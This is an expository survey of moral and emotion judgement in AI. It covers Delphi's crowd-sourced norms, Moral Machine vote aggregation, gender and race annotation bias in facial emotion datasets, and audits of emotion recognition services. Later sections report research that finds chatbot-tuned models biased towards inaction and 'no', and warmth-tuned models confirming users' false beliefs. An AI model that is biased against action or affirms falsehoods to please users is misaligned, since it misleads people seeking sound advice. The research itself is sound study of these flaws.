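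Some attempts to get moral judgements from models without specific moral training went less well. In 2021 Delphi's developers tested GPT-3, then among the strongest language models, by checking which verdict it assigned the highest probability after a description of an act. It agreed with crowd workers on whether an act was acceptable or bad 52.3 per cent of the time. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 66.1 per cent. With thirty worked examples in its instructions, the same model reached 68.9 per cent. A poor result can therefore be due to how the testers prompted the model, rather than to the model having learned nothing.

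Finding a moral direction inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Schramowski and colleagues partly addressed this gap by using their direction to steer a text generator away from toxic output, but they applied the direction themselves, so the model may not use it on its own. A model may represent which acts people condemn, as it represents which cities are in France, and still recommend one of those acts.

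### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi's developers trained an existing language model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. They did this instead of relying on the moral content the model had absorbed from the web.

That number is much larger than the number of judgments people made. About 87 per cent of the collection comes from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, in which crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. The Delphi team multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, adding context, varying the grammar and reversing verdicts. For example, they took the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings and added the claim that it is rude to do so, with "no" as the correct answer.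 If a worker's prejudice shaped the original rule, it also affects all the examples made from that rule.

The situations in Social Chemistry came from two Reddit forums (one for people who wonder whether they behaved badly, the other for confessions), a collection of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the judgements. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a critique of Delphi, noted that where the source datasets recorded who the workers were, they were overwhelmingly white and American. The Delphi team accepts this, and its later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the data as the work of educated, white crowd workers in the US.

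Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8 per cent is the average of two evaluations in which three crowd workers voted on whether each of its written answers was plausible. On the stricter task of sorting acts into good, bad and up to the individual, Delphi agreed with the original labels 80.4 per cent of the time, about twice as often as a program that always picked the most common label. Its 98 per cent score on yes-or-no questions is less impressive because the team made many of the questions by reversing familiar rules. All these figures measure agreement with crowd workers, most of whom probably came from the same narrow population.

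Delphi adjusted well to context. It rated killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. But visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist verdicts from it, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, which also found Delphi's verdicts lenient towards the rich. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. The developers added a disclaimer within days. They also report that Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

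Jiang and colleagues measured the prejudice by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3 per cent of them. The errors were concentrated in sentences about poverty and class, at 6.07 per cent, and there were none for gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate to 0.2 per cent, so some of the errors may have been accurate reports that poor people do not have the right in practice.

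This test is narrow, because a model could grant every group every right on the list and still judge a homeless man more harshly than an accountant for sleeping on a train. The team used some of the public's questions to illustrate gaps in the Norm Bank, and one of them, about Black people walking towards the user at night, had nothing to do with human rights. After the team collected new judgements on about 78,000 of the public's questions and retrained the model, the failure rate on the rights test fell to 0.7 per cent.

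Nobody could have told where these errors came from by reading the Norm Bank. The team had included 28,000 examples based on social media posts, many offensive, to teach Delphi to disapprove of prejudice, but Delphi still failed in places. It was also built on a model already trained on a vast amount of web text. An insulting verdict might come from a crowd worker, from the web, or from a clumsy generalisation that no person ever made. To separate these sources, researchers would have to retrain the model without some of the material.

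### Can a moral model merely describe?

Talat and colleagues objected to the whole undertaking. A model with the usual training penalty can at best mimic the views that the people who supplied its labels held at the time, and in their view an average of opinions is no substitute for ethics. People revise their moral views by arguing with one another, and today's dissenters may later persuade the majority. A model that returns the current average as a verdict leaves out this argument and cannot be held responsible for the verdict.

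They also criticized the data. Delphi's output that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy is medical advice, and its outputs that Mormons and pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee mix a religious rule with a health warning. The descriptions of situations are also very short. People sometimes decide differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text, so a one-line summary may not represent the situation well.

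Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people think without endorsing it. They took the approach from a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed looking for shared principles by collecting people's judgements of many cases. They argued that top-down rules would have forced a few scientists to impose their own values. Talat and colleagues replied that a judgement about how someone ought to act is a prescription, whatever its makers intend. An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), pointed out that the Delphi team's own list of stages for a machine ethics system ended with "Judge".

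The critics are right about Delphi's website, and the developers have a point about the research. The website displayed verdicts such as "It's wrong", although the data could support only descriptions such as "Most of our American crowd workers would call this wrong", which anyone could check against a survey. A version that reported how many annotators agreed, and who they were, would avoid much of this criticism, but it would still be a poor source of advice if the annotators shared a prejudice.

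In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions and that researchers could not avoid every value-laden choice. But they still argue that there is something for machines to learn, citing studies from law, anthropology and psychology as evidence that societies agree on a good deal of morality. They also follow Rawls's later view that principles of justice must sometimes overrule common opinion. In one experiment, they added explicit rules such as "do not kill" and had a program resolve conflicts between those rules and Delphi's predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on trick questions and fell by 2 points on ordinary ones. Because people still have to choose the rules, this approach returns some moral authority from the crowd to the designers.

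### The Moral Machine survey

The Moral Machine website collected moral judgments by asking visitors whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, which determined who would die. Awad and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The dilemmas varied nine things: whether the potential victims were human or animal, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The characters included doctors, pregnant women, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

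Visitors to the Moral Machine website made about 40 million decisions, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories. These visitors were self-selected: they had heard of the site, had internet access and chose to take part. Among those who answered questions about themselves, most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The large number of decisions makes random error tiny but doesn't correct for self-selection bias.

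Awad and colleagues summarised the votes with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of being spared when one attribute changes. Suppose each dilemma sets one young person against one old person, with both crossing legally in half the dilemmas and illegally in the other half. Voters spare the young person 80 per cent of the time in the legal cases and 65 per cent in the illegal ones, so they spare the old person 20 and 35 per cent of the time. The differences are 60 and 30 points, and the AMCE of being young is their average, 45 points. Because the survey varied the attributes at random, the other features even out across the two sides, so the difference isolates the effect of age on the votes.

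The real figure for age was 49 points, so voters spared the young in roughly three out of four such choices. The same AMCE would appear if three out of four voters always spared the young and the rest never did, if every voter spared them three times in four, or if most people favoured them strongly and some favoured the old. The average also doesn't show whether circumstances change people's choices, as legality did in the example.

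The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Voters also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. Preferences for fit people and for women were weaker, and the preference for letting the car stay on course was weaker still.

Awad and colleagues then grouped countries into three clusters by their voting patterns. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. Voters in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. Voters in more economically unequal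 countries distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status, and voters in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. These are correlations between national averages, and young, educated men may differ from the rest of the population in different ways in different countries.

The survey records which of two options visitors clicked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, found that when people could also choose to treat the victims equally, most did. A preference for executives over homeless people may therefore result partly from forcing respondents to choose between them. The survey also cannot show how any trained model would choose, so researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.

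### Turning votes into a rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), including several of the Moral Machine's creators, proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a machine facing a dilemma could hold an election in which models of real voters cast the votes. They built a working version from the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

The system first learns a set of weights for each voter from that person's choices, much as in the scoring formula for votes on dilemmas. One voter might have a large negative weight on the death of a child and a small negative weight on the death of a dog. The system then averages the weights over all the voters to produce a single imaginary citizen. When the car faces a new dilemma, it scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

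It isn't obvious that averaging weights gives the same result as voting. Noothigattu and colleagues address this with a condition on voting rules called swap-dominance efficiency. If every ranking that puts outcome A above outcome B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped, an efficient rule must place A at least as high as B. They prove that several well-known voting rules satisfy this condition. In the preference models they use, the outcome with the higher average score always dominates in this way. An election under any of those rules would therefore choose the outcome that the averaged weights put first, so the car can use that outcome without an election being held. The proof covers the imaginary citizen's preferences and assumes that this citizen is a fair summary of the real ones.

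*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines that assumption. Its example has two kinds of voter who both want fewer deaths, but one would sacrifice pedestrians before passengers and the other would do the opposite. If outcomes were proportional, a group with 30 per cent of voters would get its way in about 30 per cent of the cases on which the two groups disagree. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of the same length, with disputes spread evenly over all directions. When the two arrows are at right angles, the averaged arrow favours the minority in about 26 per cent of disputes. This share shrinks as the groups disagree more sharply, falling to about 12 per cent when the angle is 150 degrees.

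That calculation assumes that everyone votes honestly. If voters can exaggerate, each group has a reason to report more extreme weights than it holds. The 2023 analysis found that this contest does not always reach a stable outcome, but that whenever it does, the majority wins every dispute. One alternative is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's weights. This gives each group its proportionate share of victories, but few people would be happy with a car whose decisions depended on a random draw.

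One could also treat the votes as evidence about a moral truth rather than as interests to balance. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for rules for combining opinions that come as close as possible to an approximate "ground-truth" principle. But if most voters undervalue homeless people, any such rule will reproduce their error.

A designer can overrule the voters by leaving social status off the list of features, and public authorities sometimes call for such omissions. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, although sparing the young was among the strongest preferences the Moral Machine recorded. Awad and colleagues discussed this conflict and did not think officials had to follow the public, but said they should expect to explain themselves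 when they don't.

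## Experiments that trace a bias to a stage of training

An audit of a dataset can show that it contains a prejudice, but not that the prejudice causes a model's behaviour. To show that, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their training. If a network classifies more women than men as "happy", and the same network trained on corrected labels does not, the labels are the likely cause. Researchers can afford to retrain a small image network for this test. Large language models cost far more to train, so researchers often compare versions that a company has already released, which may differ in several ways.

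### The same smile on men and women

Before training any model, Chen and Joo looked for annotation bias by comparing men and women whose faces showed the same action units, as detected by the program OpenFace. They used three collections of web images and two sets of posed laboratory photographs. Among the human-labelled faces in AffectNet with raised lip corners (AU12) but no raised cheeks (AU6), annotators had labelled 60.8 per cent of the men and 72.5 per cent of the women "happy". The table gives the share of faces labelled "happy" for this weaker smile and for the full one.

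| Dataset | Lip corners only: men | Lip corners only: women | Full smile: men | Full smile: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (web) | 60.8% | 72.5% | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| ExpW (web) | 66.3% | 77.0% | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 82.2% | 86.8% | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 38.3% | 48.7% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Karolinska faces (laboratory) | too few | too few | 83.8% | 77.1% |

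Every gap in the web collections is statistically significant, and none in the two laboratory sets is. For the lip-corner smile, though, the Chicago gap of 10.4 points is about as large as those in AffectNet and ExpW, and it falls short of significance because the whole Chicago set has only 1,207 pictures. The full smile is better evidence that the web and laboratory sets differ, since the Chicago gap almost vanishes there and the Karolinska labels lean towards men.

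Chen and Joo think the laboratory labels are fairer because experts vet them, while untrained people label web images. A simpler possible explanation is that a laboratory label largely records which expression the photographer asked for, so it may not involve an onlooker's guess.

AffectNet also contains about 540,000 faces that people did not label. Its creators trained a network on the human labels and used it to label the rest. These machine-made labels also favour women. The gap is 3.8 points among faces with raised lip corners, compared with 8.2 in the human labels, but 7.9 points among faces without them, compared with 3.4. The comparison is rough because the two halves contain different pictures, but it suggests that a network can pass an annotation bias on to a new dataset, where people would be unlikely to trace it to human annotators.

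For anger, the bias is reversed. In AffectNet, annotators labelled 28.7 per cent of the men with lowered brows "angry" and 11.2 per cent of the women with lowered brows. In RAF-DB the figures were 29.5 and 6.1 per cent, while in ExpW the difference was small and could be due to chance. Chen and Joo controlled for only one action unit at a time, because too few pictures shared the same combination of the four that define anger. The men with lowered brows may also have had tighter lips or eyelids than the women, so these figures are weaker evidence of bias than those for happiness.

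Chen and Joo found no clear racial effect in the "happy" labels. Among ExpW faces with the full smile, annotators called 81.5 per cent of Asian, 83.3 per cent of Black and 81.0 per cent of White people happy. Middle Eastern faces had the lowest rate for this smile in both ExpW and AffectNet, at 79.8 and 71.8 per cent, which may deserve further study. Chen and Joo did not test whether annotators see the same scowl as angrier on a Black face, the stereotype that most worries critics. They found that younger people generally got more "happy" labels for the same facial movements, though the RAF-DB results partly contradict this.

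### Are action units a neutral yardstick?

All these comparisons assume that OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women. Chen and Joo checked it against 24,600 pictures coded by experts, and it was right about AU12 for 88.7 per cent of men and 88.5 per cent of women. They argue that a coder can judge a local detail like a single muscle movement without being much influenced by whose face it is on, whereas an annotator choosing an emotion word takes in the whole face.

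A detector can be equally accurate on men and women but make different kinds of error on each. For example, it might be shown 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each smiling, and make 120 mistakes on each sex. If all its mistakes on women are missed smiles, and all its mistakes on men are unsmiling faces labelled as smiling, its "smiling" group will contain 380 women, all of them smiling, and 620 men, of whom 500 are smiling. Annotators who judged every face correctly would call 100 per cent of those women happy and 81 per cent of those men. Under Chen and Joo's test, that difference would count as annotation bias.

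The laboratory pictures make such an extreme case unlikely, because the same detector showed almost no gap among the full smiles in the Chicago set. However, well-lit frontal portraits are easier to code than pictures from the web.

The detector was more accurate at recognising lowered brows in women (92.8 per cent) than in men (85.4 per cent). Chen and Joo therefore set a different threshold for each sex, which brought both figures to about 86 per cent, mainly by reducing accuracy for women. The anger results use this adjusted measure.

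### Retraining on altered labels

Chen and Joo next tested whether a network would learn the bias. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ExpW's original labels and another on altered labels. To alter the labels, they took each combination of AU6 and AU12, calculated its overall share of "happy" faces, and switched the labels of randomly chosen "unhappy" men and "happy" women until both sexes had that share.

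Before testing both networks on the Chicago pictures, they removed a few very easy faces and then enough happy women to leave 36.3 per cent of each sex happy, so that a fair network would produce equal rates. The network trained on the original labels classified 39.2 per cent of the women and 33.4 per cent of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. The network trained on the altered labels classified 36.6 per cent of the women and 36.0 per cent of the men as happy, a gap of 0.5 points.

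This is good evidence that skewed training data produced the gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Chen and Joo also balanced the second network's training set, with 3,000 pictures for each combination of sex and action units. The first network's training data therefore had both composition bias and annotation bias, while the second's had neither. A third network, trained on balanced pictures with the original labels, would have shown how much of the gap each bias caused.

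### A correction that leaves the labels alone

Randomly switching labels mislabels some faces, and Chen and Joo warn that training on falsified data may have legal implications. Their correction therefore keeps the annotators' labels and changes the training penalty.

Before an image network chooses a label, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, much like the embedding of a word. Pictures with similar lists tend to get the same label. The correction takes three pictures at a time: *i* and *j*, which show the same action units, and *k*, which shows different ones. If d is the squared distance between two lists, the added penalty, known as a triplet loss, is

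max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + α),

where α is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose *i* is a smiling woman, *j* a man with the same smile and *k* a woman with a straight mouth. A network that relies heavily on sex might put the two women closer together, with d(i, j) = 0.9 and d(i, k) = 0.6. With a margin of 0.2 the penalty is 0.5. Training pulls the two smiling faces together and pushes the two women apart, and by the time the distances are 0.3 and 0.7 the penalty is zero.

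The full loss is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times the triplet loss. Cross-entropy penalizes disagreement with the annotators' labels, and the triplet loss penalizes treating the same muscle movements differently. A developer who sets a higher λ gives the annotators' labels less relative weight.

Chen and Joo compared their method with four existing ways of making networks fairer, running each five times. The table gives the gap between the sexes in percentage points and the spread between runs.

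| Network and label | No correction | Best rival method | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, "happy" | 5.9 ± 3.5 | 2.9 ± 1.5 | 0.6 ± 2.0 |
| MobileNetV2, "happy" | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 6.2 ± 3.5 | 2.8 ± 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, "angry" | 6.4 ± 2.0 | 2.1 ± 1.8 | 1.8 ± 3.9 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the fall from 5.9 to 0.6 is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. For anger, the triplet loss and the best alternative are practically tied. The average of 0.6 has a spread of 2.0, so some runs probably still favoured women while others favoured men. A company that trains only one network could therefore still get a biased one.

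The rival methods gave weaker results, and many of them come from work on composition bias. Some try to remove information about sex from the network's internal lists. One of the rival methods widened the gap for "happy" on ResNet-50 to 7.6 points. A developer who assumes that all bias comes from the choice of pictures may therefore apply a repair that does little for biased labels.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

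Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested chatbots' moral advice by rewording the questions and checking whether the advice stayed the same. They looked for omission bias, which is a preference for inaction, and yes–no bias, which is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of which action that answer supports.

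404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a scenario in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

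Detecting omission bias requires changing the situation as well as the wording. Suppose you are already sitting with your roommate and the meeting is about to start, so helping now means staying where you are. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer.

| Question | Always helps | Always does nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting: do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
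| In the meeting: do you stay rather than help? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

A respondent who always does nothing and one who always says "no" give the same answers to the first and third questions. Researchers can tell them apart by their answers to the second and fourth.

### People and four chatbots compared

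In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, for example over medically assisted suicide or exposing unethical practices at work. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought.

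In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Strict rule-following therefore can't explain the result, because a strict rule-follower would act whenever the rule required it.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but some of this apparent altruism may be omission bias. 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a useful job that one hates.

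Study 2, with 474 new participants, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question reversed their advice. Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as the exception in an earlier version of the paper. Study 3, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum and asked about both acting and not acting. The difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

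Omission bias and yes–no bias need different explanations. People have long shown omission bias in psychology experiments, so a model could have learned it from human writing and then exaggerated it. People in these studies showed hardly any yes–no bias, so a model had little to copy.

### A base model, a chatbot and Centaur

Dolan explains that in Study 4, Cheung, Maier and Lieder looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose files are public. The first was the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the second was Meta's chatbot version, and the third was Centaur, which other researchers had made by tuning Llama 3.1 on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases.

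The base model did not show these biases, which suggests that training on human text alone is not enough to produce them. Centaur had further training and did not show them either, so the remaining explanation is the particular tuning that makes a model a chatbot. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". The published abstract says more cautiously that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning.

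The annotators who called smiling women happier were prejudiced about the very thing they were labelling, whereas the people who rate a chatbot's answers probably have no fondness for the word "no" and have little chance to notice a habit of using it. A rater who sees "Should I report her?" may sensibly prefer an answer that begins "No, talk to her first". Another, who sees "Should I keep quiet?", may just as sensibly prefer "No, raise it with her". A model trained on thousands of such preferences could still learn that "no" is a good way to begin, and then begin that way even when there is no third option. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits Maier's conclusion that ratings of individual answers are not enough to reveal such biases and that developers need tests of consistency.

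### How far Study 4 can be trusted

The base model may have shown no bias only because it answers direct questions almost at random. Suppose that a base model would say "no" 70 per cent of the time when it engages with the dilemma, a lead of 40 points over "yes", but that three quarters of its answers are random, split evenly between the two. It would then say "no" 55 per cent of the time overall, and the lead would shrink to 10 points. Chatbot tuning might reveal a preference that was already there by making the model answer the question. Centaur is less open to this objection, because its developers trained it to make choices in experiments. But they trained it on human choices, which would tend to remove a bias that people lack.

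The comparison also treats chatbot tuning as a single step, although tuning combines sample answers, ratings and often extra examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Any of these could encourage the model to answer "no". Maier may be right to blame people's preferences, but comparing a model before and after the whole process cannot separate the effect of the ratings from the rest. The evidence also comes from one model family and a small set of situations. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that the 13 moral dilemmas are a small set, and they offer a larger benchmark.

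Later work has also questioned whether yes–no bias is a single bias. A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word, or favouring the position where that answer is printed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by asking models both whether they approve of a proposal and whether they oppose it, swapping the printed order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment covered twenty dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million answers.

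With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 (a complete pull towards "no") to 1 (a complete pull towards "yes"). A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and a bias towards the option printed last for −0.21, though Huang had fewer usable answers from this model than planned. The results showed no clear bias against positive verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 at its lowest reasoning setting and would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question put forward.

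Huang tested finished models, so these results do not identify which stage of training caused the bias. They do weaken one explanation based on human preferences. Raters who like cautious advice might make a model less likely to endorse action, but it is hard to see why they would want it to favour whichever option is listed second, so some of the bias looks like an unintended result of training.

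The answer format also matters. When Huang described a dilemma and its two possible courses and let the models reply in their own words, the models committed to one course 97.5 per cent of the time. Their choices agreed well with their numerical ratings of the same courses. An employee who lays out both options to a chatbot may therefore get steadier advice than one who asks for a yes or no. But many users ask "Should I…?", and Huang's free-text test did not include such questions.

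### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) challenge the before-and-after reasoning with a different kind of experiment. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, they studied 32 cognitive biases, including framing effects, loss aversion and a preference for the status quo. They began with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions and answers used to turn each into an assistant.

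Both base models scored close to zero on the biases that Itzhak and colleagues report in detail. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39, out of a maximum of 1. Researchers comparing scores before and after tuning would have concluded that tuning was the source, as those in Study 4 did.

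Itzhak and colleagues then tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's datasets as well as their own, with three random starts for each combination. Each resulting model had a list of 32 bias scores. The lists grouped better by base model than by tuning data, whereas the reverse would be expected if the tuning data had created the biases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two public datasets. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that most of the biases originate in pretraining, and that tuning brings them out and modifies them.

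These findings may not apply directly to moral advice. The 32 biases do not include the yes–no bias, and the closest to omission bias is the preference for the status quo. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two base models. The swapped datasets also had the same purpose, teaching a model to follow instructions. Llama's chatbot tuning and Centaur's psychology data differed much more, and a larger difference in tuning data could well have a larger effect.

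The two results can both be right. Chatbot tuning may be necessary for a bias to appear, while pretraining determines which biases can appear. This explanation is plausible for omission bias, since pretraining text includes writing by people who prefer inaction, but less so for the yes–no bias, where the evidence that chatbot tuning is the cause is stronger.

### Evidence from other model families

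A much larger comparison makes Study 4's reliance on one model family less of a worry. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and many colleagues (2026), including Cheung, measured how well models match people's behaviour before and after the training that makes them assistants. The dataset has about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants, and the models come from the Qwen3, Llama3 and OLMo3 families, according to TokenFeed's *Helpful AI is bad at being human. Base models are not*. Assistant training consistently weakened the match across families and model sizes. The loss was greater in newer generations, even though their base models had become better at matching people. Centaur did much better than ordinary assistants, including on tasks outside its training data, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to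 simulate human behavior*.

These findings make it more likely that Llama's chatbot version was not an exception. However, they do not measure omission bias or yes–no bias. Being less like people is also not always a fault, because a model that no longer made any human reasoning errors would match people's behaviour less well too.

*AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, that tested the effect of tuning directly by changing it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tuned four openly available models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more errors and were more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, especially when the user mentioned feeling sad. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so tuning the models for warmth also reproduced a human weakness.

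That experiment was about facts and started from finished chatbots. Researchers could study moral advice in the same way by tuning one base model on several sets of ratings, some rewarding caution and some rewarding directness. They could then ask each version both whether to report the colleague and whether to keep quiet.

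## Tests of finished emotion recognition systems

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial system, but they can audit it with inputs that ideally differ only in the group of the person shown or described. To find out whether the system copied a bias from people, auditors must also have people judge the same inputs, and few have done so.

### Portraits of basketball players

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. Rhue explained in The Conversation that the players are men of similar age and fitness who dress alike and look at the camera, so the portraits differ in little besides race and expression.

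On average, Face++ scored the Black players as twice as angry as the white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Averages like these can differ without any bias in the service if one group smiles less. Suppose a service gives every faint smile an anger score of 20 and every broad smile a score of 1, whatever the player's race. If 60 per cent of the Black players and 30 per cent of the white players smile faintly, and the rest smile broadly, the averages are 12.4 and 6.7, almost a twofold gap.

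Rhue therefore matched players on their smiles, which Face++ scores from 0 to 100, separately from emotions. The method, coarsened exact matching, groups faces into bands of similar smile scores and compares players only within the same band. This would remove the gap in the example above, but a gap remained in Rhue's data. Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, had smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1. Face++ rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry.

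Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap closed as their smiles widened. A network would produce Microsoft's pattern if it judged unclear faces by what is usual for similar-looking people. Ambiguity does not explain the Face++ result as easily, because broad smiles are rarely ambiguous.

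The matching relies on smile scores from Face++ itself. If the service overrated Black players' smiles, the matched players were not smiling equally, and part of the gap in anger scores could reflect a real difference in expression. Players with equal smiles may also differ in how relaxed their brows are. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion scores, so nobody can repeat the Microsoft half of the audit.

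Rhue didn't ask people to rate the portraits, so the audit can't show that the services copied a human bias, though other research makes this plausible. In *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception*, observers rated single Black faces in line with the stereotype of Black aggression. But they rated a crowd of twelve Black people as less angry than one Black person, and a crowd of twelve white people as angrier than one white person, perhaps because they were correcting for prejudice. Human bias can change direction with the setting, so a fair comparison would need people to judge the same 400 portraits.

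### Newer face models

Khan and Stinson (2025) came closest to a replication in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They tested two research networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, using FairFace, a collection of faces balanced across seven apparent races. They then sampled 2,650 predictions and checked which of the people were smiling or had neutral faces.

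Of the White faces that the networks labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, disgust or contempt), 23.4 per cent were smiling. The figure was 33 per cent for Black faces, 35.2 for Indian, 35.6 for East Asian and 37.7 for Southeast Asian. Neutral faces made up 32.7 per cent of the negative predictions for White people and 51.2 per cent for Black people. These results look more like a general disadvantage for people who aren't White than a stereotype about Black anger.

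However, these figures are the share of negative predictions that were smiling faces, not the share of smiling faces that were labelled negative. A network could give a negative label to 10 per cent of smiling faces and 50 per cent of all others, regardless of race. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 are smiling, it makes 300 negative predictions, and 17 per cent of them are smiling faces. If 700 are smiling, it makes 220, and 32 per cent are smiling faces. FairFace balances race but not expression, so a difference in how often people smile in its pictures could produce much of the gap. Rhue's matching guards against this problem.

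Khan and Stinson suspect a composition bias, since dark-skinned people made up only 4 per cent of the training images they sampled. They also wanted to check the labels for stereotypes, but they had too few dark-skinned faces, and they had no human judgements of the FairFace pictures for comparison.

### Chatbots that look at pictures

Developers can now read emotion from faces with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, instead of a specialised network. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on 3,500 AffectNet pictures, 500 for each of seven emotion labels, after marking whether each person's teeth were visible. The best model, GPT-4o, agreed with the dataset's label for 56 per cent of the faces with visible teeth and 45 per cent of the others, averaged over the seven emotions. Guessing would give 14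 per cent. A network trained specifically on faces fell from 46 per cent when teeth were visible to 39 per cent when they were not, though a few small models did relatively better when the teeth were hidden.

In this dataset, teeth are visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces, 146 of the sad ones and 112 of the neutral ones. A model that relies on visible teeth to detect happiness will often be right, but it may misjudge someone who smiles with closed lips.

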